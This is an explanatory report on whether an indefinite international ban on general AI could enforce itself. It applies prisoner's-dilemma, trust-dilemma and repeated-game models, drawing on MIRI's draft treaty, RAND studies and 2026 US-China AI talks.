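# Could an indefinite ban on general AI enforce itself? Repeated-game and treaty-stability models

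## What is an indefinite ban on general AI, and who would enforce it?

An indefinite ban on general AI would be an international agreement, with no planned end, under which states neither build general AI nor let others build it on their territory. General AI means AI able to do most intellectual work across fields. Narrow systems, such as a program that reads medical scans, would stay legal. No such agreement exists, but researchers can still study whether one would last by using models of bargains among parties who answer to no higher authority. They use repeated-game theory to study rivals who face each other again and again. In work on treaty stability, much of it about environmental agreements, they study which states would join a treaty and stay in it.

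### What the ban would forbid and permit

Two recent proposals would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, which is a more distant target than general AI. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues briefly for a prohibition in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), asking each member country to ensure that nobody develops such a system within its borders. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, went further and published a draft treaty of fifteen articles in November 2025.

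In practice, the draft treaty would restrict much more than superintelligence, because inspectors cannot measure how general or intelligent a system is but can count the arithmetic used to train it. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, states would prohibit any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. MIRI cites a 2025 estimate that about 30 general-purpose models had already used more than 10^25, ten times the limit for new training runs.

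Developers could still carry out smaller runs, but for those between 10^22 and 10^24 operations they would have to report their code and data and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10^22 operations would not have to be reported. The treaty's technical body could also authorize specialized runs, such as medical ones, and research on narrow applications such as diagnosis or industrial automation would still be allowed. Owners of chip clusters larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or the equivalent (roughly $500,000 of hardware in 2025), would have to move them into monitored facilities. Most household computing falls well below that threshold.

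MIRI's draft also restricts research, which is more intrusive. Better algorithms and chips let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed limit on training permits more capable systems every year. The draft therefore lets the technical body revise the thresholds, and it controls or prohibits work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many sites, and on methods that would sharply advance general-purpose systems. An indefinite ban probably needs such rules, though a five-year agreement might work without them.

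Unlike an indefinite ban, a pause has a scheduled end. Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) uses as a test case, has the United States and China stop frontier development in 2035 and resume in 2040. An indefinite ban gives governments no such date to prepare for, but it need not be permanent. MIRI's draft agreement has a review conference every three years and lets a state withdraw on 12 months' notice. MIRI describes the agreement as buying time for research into the safe design of superhuman minds, so it evidently thinks the world might one day want to lift the ban.

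### Where matters stand in December 2026

No ban is in force, and the two governments whose consent matters most are discussing something much more limited. Outside government, a call in autumn 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence drew signatures from leading AI scientists and from political figures as far apart as Susan Rice, a former US national security advisor, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Miotti also counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who want binding limits, up to a ban, but concedes that there is minimal interest in Washington in international cooperation.

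American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington within days, and at its close the two governments announced a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not imply that the talks concern superintelligence in MIRI's sense. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Michael Kratsios,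 the White House science and technology director, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the Dialogue in Shenzhen would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met there on November 19, on the margins of an Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent then announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. The Reuters report of his remarks, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026),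 mentions no separate session of the Dialogue, no shared testing methods and no progress on the alert channel.

Trump told NBC News that he and Xi both thought guardrails, at least minimal ones, were a good thing. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions (B.T., *Trump*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how their understanding on military AI would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

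All of this concerns the use of AI in war and the handling of accidents, and it doesn't restrict what either country may build. MIRI's sketch of a path to a treaty puts secure channels between senior officials near the beginning, after a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and before negotiations over verifiable limits on training. The September agreement is an early step on that path, and neither government is obliged to take another. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A government that sees its lead as its protection will want to know how a ban would affect that lead and who would stop the other side from cheating.

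### Why the parties would have to enforce it themselves

Governments would enforce the ban against companies. Under MIRI's draft, each signatory makes a domestic agency responsible for enforcement, and a laboratory that trains a forbidden model breaks the law of the country where it is located. No higher authority can enforce the ban against governments in the same way.

The draft provides for international inspectors, who could pause a training run if they found something alarming. But they would work on a state's territory, and a state that had decided to break the treaty could expel them. An Executive Council sits above the technical body and acts by unanimous consent. Its only members at first are the United States and China. The Council may confirm a violation and then require closer monitoring, tell the violator to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. A finding against either founding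 member would therefore seem to need that country's own vote. The draft also mentions appeals to the United Nations Security Council, where both countries hold a veto.

The remaining option is for the other signatories to act. Given credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, they may restrict its trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military strikes. A treaty can make these steps lawful, but states must still choose to take them. Each step brings lost trade or a risk of war for the state that takes it, and its leaders at the time will weigh those consequences, whatever their predecessors signed.

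So the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer joining to staying out, and complying to cheating, without an outside enforcer. Gan takes this standard from the economist Scott Barrett, who argued in 2003 that environmental treaties work when their terms make both participation and compliance self-enforcing. Parties must also prefer punishing a violator to ignoring the violation. If punishing would leave them worse off, a government that knows this has little reason to fear the threat.

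Rivals have made such agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic arms, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. Gan observes that these agreements relied on terms that the parties could check. A government can learn from inspections what its rival has done, but enforcement comes from how the government then responds, or from how the rival expected it to respond.

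### Players, payoffs and repeated play

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The people or groups making the choices are called players. In the simplest model of a ban, the players are two states, A and B, each able to build general AI. Each either keeps the ban or breaks it. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player cares about, including safety, power and money.

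Two states that can each keep or break the ban give four possible outcomes, and if the states are alike, four payoffs describe them all. T is a state's payoff when it alone breaks the ban, and S is its payoff when it alone keeps the ban. C is what each state gets when both keep the ban, and R is what each gets when both race to build general AI. (Textbooks often use R for the reward of cooperation, but here it stands for the race.) The running example uses T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

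| | B keeps the ban | B breaks the ban |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the ban | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A breaks the ban | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The numbers come from an illustration in Gan's paper, which builds them from assumptions about survival, control and cost. Survival is worth 1 to each state. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split evenly unless one pulls ahead alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither state advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and holding back costs 0.2. When both hold back, each has a 90 percent chance of enjoying survival and half the control, less the cost of the pause:

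C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

A lone violator faces a higher risk but takes all the control:

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

The same arithmetic gives 1.0 for a race (0.6 × 3 − 0.8) and 0.6 for the state that waits while its rival advances (0.8 × 1 − 0.2).

Gan writes that the values of survival and control are not based on evidence and that the other inputs are also illustrative. In Gan's paper, the four payoffs are totals for a single review period, after which the contest ends. This report instead uses them as yearly payoffs, to show how much each complication changes the result. They are not estimates for the real United States or China. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling all four numbers, or adding ten to each, would not change any state's choice. The order of the numbers and the relative size of the gaps do matter, and whether real governments rank the outcomes in this order is disputed.

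An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by switching alone. Suppose first that the states play the game once. If B keeps the ban, A gets 2.5 by keeping it and 3.2 by breaking it. If B breaks the ban, A gets 0.6 by keeping it and 1.0 by breaking it. A does better by breaking the ban either way, and so does B. In the only equilibrium, both states therefore break the ban and race, and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both kept the ban. With these payoffs, the ban would not be self-enforcing if each state decided only once. The temptation, which is the immediate gain from breaking the ban while the other state keeps it, is T − C, or 0.7.

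States rarely face each other only once. In a repeated game, the players make the same choice again each year and can see, perhaps imperfectly, what happened before. A government can therefore make its choice conditional, for instance by keeping the ban next year only if the other state kept it this year. Breaking the ban still gains a state an extra 0.7 immediately, but it may now lead to racing instead of mutual restraint in later years, at a loss of C − R, or 1.5, each year. An indefinite ban corresponds to a repeated game with no known last round.

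The discount factor, written δ (delta), determines how heavily those later years count. It is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a state puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 2.5 counts as 2.25 if it arrives in one year and 2.025 if it arrives in two. A payoff of C every year forever, starting now, adds up to C/(1 − δ). For a government with δ at 0.9, permanent mutual restraint is worth 25 and an endless race is worth 10. With δ at 0.5, they are worth 5 and 2.

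## Is restraint a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

The running example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states break the ban although both would prefer mutual restraint. That result depends on the order of the payoffs, T > C > R > S. A modest change in the assumptions behind the payoffs changes that order, and a treaty must then serve a different purpose.

Suppose one careless developer is as dangerous as two, so that a lone race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe instead of Gan's 20 percent. T then falls from 3.2 to 2.2 (0.6 × 5 − 0.8), below the 2.5 that each state gets from mutual restraint, and S falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A state now keeps the ban if it expects its rival to keep it, but still races if it expects its rival to race, because racing then gives it 1.0 and restraint only 0.4. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria, so the game is a trust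 dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

If the risk is the same whether one state advances or both do, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when that risk reaches 34 percent. Above 70 percent, a state keeps the ban even if its rival breaks it, because half the control of a world that will probably not survive isn't worth racing for.

| Order of payoffs | Name | What keeps a state in the ban |
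|---|---|---|
| T > C > R > S | Prisoner's dilemma | Fear of what follows a violation |
| C > T and R > S | Trust dilemma | Confidence that the rival will keep it |
| C > T and S > R | Harmony | Its own interest, with or without a treaty |
| T > R > C > S | Deadlock | Nothing, since both states prefer the race |

A trust dilemma still leaves a treaty with work to do. Let q be the chance, in a state's own estimate, that its rival will keep the ban. The state does better by keeping it only if

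q > (R − S) / ((R − S) + (C − T))

With the altered payoffs this is 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. So a state that is only 60 percent sure that its rival will hold back will race, although it would much prefer that neither did.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. In the model, exactly one country will build general AI, and it receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to build it. If only one accelerates, the country that keeps the baseline pace builds it with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophic risk.

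Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and if it exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 0.2 for x, the gain is 2.4, so both countries race if c is below 2.4. If c is higher, the game becomes a trust dilemma, despite the report's title. Against a rival that has already accelerated, a country always does better by racing because it faces c either way, so no level of danger in this model makes a country hold back alone.

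The RAND model's baseline pace differs from a ban, however, because two careful countries each keep an even chance of winning A, whereas nobody wins it under an indefinite ban. A government that would prefer an even gamble on A or B to the present balance of power would be more tempted to defect than the formula implies, while one that sees B as subjection to its rival might be less tempted.

Abraham and colleagues also include the returns that countries earn from incremental progress before general AI arrives. If each country must choose one pace permanently, and general AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, these returns carry nine times the weight of the final prize. An interim advantage of only 0.1 for the careful pace then offsets a temptation that exceeds c by 0.9. Under a ban, the interim returns could easily favor the violator, since more capable systems presumably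 earn more.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, starts from a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Adding destabilizing weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

Outside the formal models, people who see a prisoner's dilemma usually point to how much a country could gain by defecting. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes this view and quotes two writers who hold it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks an arms control agreement would be extremely unstable because breakout is too easy and the advantage too great. Hunter Ash contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can hold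 without using. He argues that a country that honors an AI ban has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds a system and keeps control of it. He therefore thinks a ban makes sense only if the chance of doom is well over half.

### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions of those who want the United States to race. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and care above all about survival. They then argue that these assumptions make even a lone race dangerous, for three reasons:

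- A rival that sees the project coming has reason to attack data centers and chip plants before it is complete.
- A system able to overpower the armies of great powers also threatens its maker if control fails. Only a very rapid jump in capability could give such an advantage, and a rapid jump leaves little time to develop methods of control.
- Whoever commands the system at home could overpower the rest of the country, so the United States might win the race and lose its democracy.

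If these dangers outweigh the gains from winning, C exceeds T. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. They evidently mean 2 for a lone racer and 0 for its restrained rival, though their table swaps these two. With those payoffs, restraint is worthwhile for a state if there is just over a one-in-nine chance that its rival will comply, which supports their view that verification need not be close to perfect. But the threshold is this low because the gap between 10 and 2 is wide. If C were only slightly above T, a state would need to be nearly certain that its rival would comply.

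The argument also depends on states valuing survival more than the gains from winning. A government that values dominance for its own sake has a higher T. Even a purely defensive state may race, as Katzke and Futerman show with an example. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance no better than extinction, racing carries the smaller risk.

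Their argument is also harder to apply to general AI. They focus on superintelligence because it makes the clearest case for a decisive advantage. They note that a state might gain more from spreading general AI through the economy than from building it first. They also expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because the military and civilian uses of general-purpose systems are almost impossible to tell apart.

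The August essay reaches a trust dilemma with fewer assumptions. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. Winning is worth W, losing is worth −W, and doom, which strikes both sides, is worth D, a large negative number. The winner loses control with probability p. A lone builder therefore gets (1 − p)W + pD, which is below 0 when

p > W / (W + |D|)

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma at a 10 percent risk of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1 percent risk if doom is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of over 50 percent is right only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good.

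This formula does not include how bad it would be to lose, so *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* correctly concludes that fear of losing can never turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But the fear still matters for a treaty, because it raises how sure a state must be that its rival will show restraint. With a 20 percent risk of doom, and doom nine times as bad as winning is good, a state needs to be 44 percent sure. If losing is also three times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be 62 percent sure.

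The value assigned to doom relative to winning is a judgment about what leaders want. A reader commented under the essay that winning might be worth far more to a leader who expects superintelligence to bring something close to immortality.

### One model with both games

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model that can produce either game. Two states choose once between racing toward superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A safe win is worth 1, and four variables determine the rest:

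- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 the loser does just as well.
- The cost of lost control falls on both states, and it can exceed the value of a safe win.
- Technological uncertainty is meant to capture doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas somebody always wins, so it works as the share of luck in who does.

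Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, while a state that wins after pausing never does. They take the 15 percent from expert surveys and mean it to cover permanent loss of control as well as extinction. Median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers in one large survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

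The variables combine into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause out of self-interest. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

For two evenly matched states, the formulas give the following borders, with the cost of lost control measured in multiples of a safe win.

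| Conditions | A mutual pause becomes stable at | Pausing is best whatever the rival does at |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Uncertainty favors restraint because it reduces how much racing alone improves a state's chance of winning. A state that races alone from an even start wins 82 percent of the time when uncertainty is low and 68 percent when it is moderate. A smaller winner's advantage also favors restraint because losing safely is then less bad.

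A large lead creates the Subversion world, in which the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. In one winner-take-all example with low uncertainty, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states chose the same policy. The Subversion world then arises when the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6. A treaty in that world would have to restrain only the laggard.

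But the model describes a pause, so if both states hold back, one of them still builds superintelligence safely later, and the leader expects to be that one. Under an indefinite ban, neither state builds it. If a permanent standstill is worth 0.5 to each state, halfway between a safe win and a safe loss, the leader becomes the state that most needs persuading. The 88 percent leader would have joined a mutual pause even if losing control did no harm, but it joins the ban only if that harm is above about 2.2. The laggard joins however small the harm is, because 0.5 is better than its 38 percent chance of winning by racing alone.

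### Governments act on the game they perceive

Roussel and colleagues stress that states respond to perceived harm, which the researchers think is rising. Their evidence includes the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that year, and the safety institutes governments founded afterwards. They conclude that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than most people assume.

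The American president's statements since then suggest a prisoner's dilemma rather than a problem of trust. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports Donald Trump saying in September that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins". Two weeks later, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he likened the fears to hoaxes and said he would rather not integrate with China "because we're leading by a lot". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also describes him as putting American dominance first. A government that really saw little risk and an enormous gain from winning would be in a prisoner's dilemma, or even a deadlock. But remarks to reporters are weak evidence of what a government would accept in a negotiation, and by November Trump was calling minimal guardrails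 a good thing.

China may see a different game. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, but warn that American talk of a race could push it into one. An American offer of restraint might not reassure Beijing either. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) cites Chinese experts who see both the American calls to slow down and the calls not to stop as attempts to contain China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so the article shows only that this interpretation is circulating.

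When two governments believe they are playing different games, the more tempted one decides the result. Suppose A thinks racing alone carries a 40 percent risk and B thinks it carries 20 percent. The payoff from racing alone, T, is then 2.2 for A and 3.2 for B. B will break the ban if doing so has no consequences, and A will race too if it knows this. A's preference for restraint can't sustain the ban unless the treaty gives B a reason to comply.

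Governments can also misread each other. In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, Plous (1993) argued that by the later Cold War both superpowers preferred mutual reductions to every other outcome, but each believed the other would most like to arm alone, a situation Plous called a perceptual dilemma. The evidence included surveys in which members of the Australian parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated what Soviet and American leaders wanted. An earlier paper by Plous, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), drew on answers from the US Senate. Politicians have reasons to describe their own side as peaceful, so such surveys probably overstate the goodwill. A second paper by Plous with the same title (1987) reported an experiment in which disarmament initiatives produced more cooperation among people in a perceptual dilemma than among people in a prisoner's dilemma. If Washington and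 Beijing are misreading each other, visible first steps could help a lot, but if either is really tempted to cheat, it can take advantage of those steps.

Perceptions would also change during a long ban. If the safety research that MIRI hopes for succeeded, it would lower the risk of racing. If that risk fell from 40 percent to 20 percent for a lone racer, T would rise from 2.2 back to 3.2, and a trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Decades without an accident could have the same effect even without any research. Rendall and colleagues see such complacency in how states behave as if nuclear deterrence will always work because it has worked so far.

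### Would every state that understood the danger want to join?

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a government would have no incentive to rush ahead if it understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders. It claims that such a government would want to join a treaty and help enforce it, out of fear for its own people's lives.

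A government that is nearly certain that general AI would cause a catastrophe would refrain from building it even without a treaty, because winning the race would be as fatal as losing it. It would still want a treaty to stop governments that disagree about the danger.

At lower risks, understanding the danger isn't enough to ensure restraint. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* concedes that some state might be reckless enough to accept a 5 percent chance of killing everyone for a 95 percent chance of great power. By the August essay's formula, a state would refuse those odds only if it thought doom more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a certain market size, even firms that understand the danger race, although reaching general AI has a negative expected value for them.

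A state can also want a ban to exist without wanting to comply with it. In the running example, both states would gladly sign, but each would then gain by cheating. Most of the expert estimates that Roussel and colleagues cite are far below certainty, so a government could take them seriously, join in good faith and still be tempted to cheat.

If a government remains unconvinced of the threat, the website proposes that a coalition of states that do see it use monitoring, enforcement and, if necessary, military force. That may work, but it would work by penalizing violations, which is also how a treaty has to restrain states in a prisoner's dilemma.

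## When can repeated dealings keep two states in a ban?

In a prisoner's dilemma, the threat of a race in later years can keep a state that is tempted to leave in the ban, if its government cares enough about those years.

### How patient a state must be

Suppose A and B both follow the same rule: keep the ban as long as both have always kept it, and race forever after any violation. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. If A keeps the ban, it receives C every year, for a total of C/(1 − δ). If A breaks the ban now, it receives T once and R in every later year:

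T + δR + δ²R + … = T + δR/(1 − δ)

A does at least as well by keeping the ban if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

With the running payoffs, the lowest δ at which a government keeps the ban is 0.7/2.2, or 0.32. A government with δ at 0.9 compares 25 from keeping the ban with 12.2 from breaking it. With δ at 0.5 it compares 5 with 4.2 and still complies, but with δ at 0.2 it compares 3.1 with 3.5 and cheats. Delaying the violation doesn't change the answer, because the same calculation applies every year.

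Racing forever is also the harshest punishment B can impose on A, since A can always secure 1.0 a year by racing too. So if δ is below 0.32, no other punishment within this game will keep both states in the ban year after year.

A threshold of 0.32 is low, since a government could value next year's payoffs at about a third of this year's and still comply. But the derivation assumes that B notices the violation within a year, that B can then race on equal terms, and that the payoffs never change. If a breakout settled the contest at once, B would have no way to punish it, and unreliable signals would sometimes set off a race when nobody had cheated.

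### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

The general result behind this calculation is the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who discount the future. In a two-player game, it applies to any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of choices could produce and that gives each player more than the other could hold it down to. For each such pair, the endlessly repeated game has an equilibrium with exactly those payoffs if both players are patient enough, meaning that their discount factors are close enough to 1. The equilibrium is "subgame-perfect", which means that no player gains by departing from the plan alone at any point, even after someone has already broken it. With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition.

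The hard part of the proof is giving a state a reason to punish when it loses by doing so. That reason could be a further punishment for failing to punish, but the further punishment also needs enforcing. In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, each player keeps the other's payoff as low as it can for a fixed period, and then both return to the original arrangement. If either player departs from this during the period, the period starts again.

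In the running example, the punishment is a temporary race. A one-year race deters cheating if δ is at least 0.47, and a two-year race if δ is at least 0.35. Punishment therefore need not last forever, which matters if members want to save the treaty after a violation.

The theorem covers many arrangements besides mutual restraint. Suppose B always keeps the ban while A breaks it three years out of four. B then averages about 1.08 a year and A about 3.03. Since B gets slightly more than the 1.0 it would get from a race, two sufficiently patient states could sustain even this lopsided arrangement. Racing forever is also an equilibrium for any δ, because neither state gains by holding back alone.

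The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes will occur. Repetition makes a lasting ban possible, but the states must still come to expect restraint from each other, much as in a trust dilemma. A written treaty could help even without an enforcer, because each government can learn from it which arrangement the other has in mind and what will count as breaking it.

### Would both sides cancel the punishment?

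Suppose A breaks the ban and both states begin to race. Each now gets 1.0 a year, but would get 2.5 if both returned to restraint. A will propose that they overlook the violation just this once, and B gains 1.5 a year by agreeing. If A foresees this, it expects to get 3.2 in the year it cheats and 2.5 a year afterward. That is better than never cheating, so the threat of a race does not deter a state that expects both sides to call it off.

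Farrell and Maskin (1989) turned this objection into a test in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the plan has no stage, including punishments, that both players would rather swap for another of its stages. Grim trigger and temporary races fail this test because both players prefer the cooperative stage to the punishment.

The remedy is a punishment that the injured state likes. After A's violation, A stays paused for one year while B advances, and then both return to the ban. A gets S in that year of penance instead of C, so it gains T − C by cheating and loses δ(C − S) a year later. The penance deters A if

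δ ≥ (T − C)/(C − S)

This is 0.7/1.9, or 0.37. A must also be willing to serve the penance. It would gain 0.4 by racing during that year, but would then face a new year of penance, which would lower its payoff by 1.9δ. It therefore accepts the penance if δ is at least 0.21. B gets 3.2 during the penance instead of 2.5, so it has no reason to waive it.

A longer penance is harsher, but A is more likely to refuse it. Two years of penance would deter cheating with δ as low as 0.29, but A would accept that penance only if δ were at least 0.46.

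| Punishment for a violation | Smallest δ at which it works | Would both states cancel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Racing forever | 0.32 | Yes |
| Two years of racing | 0.35 | Yes |
| One year of racing | 0.47 | Yes |
| One year of penance | 0.37 | No |
| Two years of penance | 0.46 | No |

The threshold is 0.37 rather than 0.32 because the penance lasts exactly one year. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989), a short companion note, reports that renegotiation-proof punishments can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at the same discount factors as grim trigger. In the running example, the threshold returns to about 0.32 if a public lottery after the first year of penance gives a roughly even chance of a second.

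van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already shown that the punishing player can always profit from punishing in this game. That matters because Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a faulty step in Farrell and Maskin's general proof and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions. The calculation for the running example doesn't rely on that step. The prisoner's dilemma is a favorable case, however. In most of the games Farrell and Maskin study, including rivalry between two firms over prices or output, renegotiation rules out some of the cooperative deals that threats could otherwise sustain.

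### Can a state give back a lead?

The penance works in the repeated game because an even split of strategic control returns as soon as the penance ends. In practice, capabilities accumulate. Inspectors could supervise the deletion of a model and the return of borrowed chips, but B's engineers would still know what they had learned.

A lasting gain for B is a problem only if it puts B ahead of A. A's violation gave A a lead, so a penance that only lets B catch up would restore equality, and neither state would need to give anything back. If B instead keeps 60 percent of the control for good, then by Gan's arithmetic it gets 2.86 a year under the ban and A gets 2.14. This deters A more strongly, but it also gives B a reason to want A found guilty. With δ at 0.9, a guilty verdict would give B almost 4 more than the 25 it gets from a ban that nobody breaks.

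A more basic objection to using AI development as the penance is that it lets B do what the ban forbids. In the running example, a lone developer brings a 20 percent chance of catastrophe whether or not the treaty allows the development. Even a penance that restores equality leaves both states closer to general AI than they were before the violation.

A ban would do better with a penalty in some other form. Farrell and Maskin's conditions require only that the injured state be no worse off while it punishes, and that the violator prefer the penalty to racing. Giving up chips might meet both conditions. MIRI's draft would let its council tell a violator to hand them over, and the other side could return them later. Suspending trade benefits might also work, provided it doesn't hurt the punisher too.

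### Restraint when capabilities accumulate

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds accumulation into the game. It appeared in September 2026, the same month that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh study when companies would slow down without being forced, so the players are two profit-maximizing firms, but they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

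At every moment each firm chooses a speed of development, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so it can stop growing but never falls. A safety threshold, which stands for the progress of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When the leader is above it, the risk depends on how far above it the leader is, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's.

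The paper compares racing at full speed with "pacing". Two equal firms that pace follow the threshold upward at speed g. If one is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader waits for it only if the threshold isn't too far behind. Otherwise the leader prefers to race on, because it would lose too much growth by waiting while the danger continued. The catch-up phase is similar to a penance that restores equality.

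Which behavior is an equilibrium depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster at which a race starting from the threshold would have the same value as it does under the actual risk.

| Effective hazard | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, and equal firms cannot pace permanently |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
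| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

These results are for strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the threshold, not on who cheated before. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms are better off racing, much as in the deadlock of the previous section. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. It is larger because the rival's advance hurts the firm whether or not the firm slows down, so it takes a greater hazard to make a firm slow down when its rival never does.

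When the effective hazard is between the cutoffs, a firm's decision to slow down depends on whether it trusts its rival to pace as well. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead can slow down until its rival catches up, which is better than racing if the rival will then pace too. If the rival will keep racing, the firm gets 0.340 by slowing down briefly and 0.345 by racing at once, so it races.

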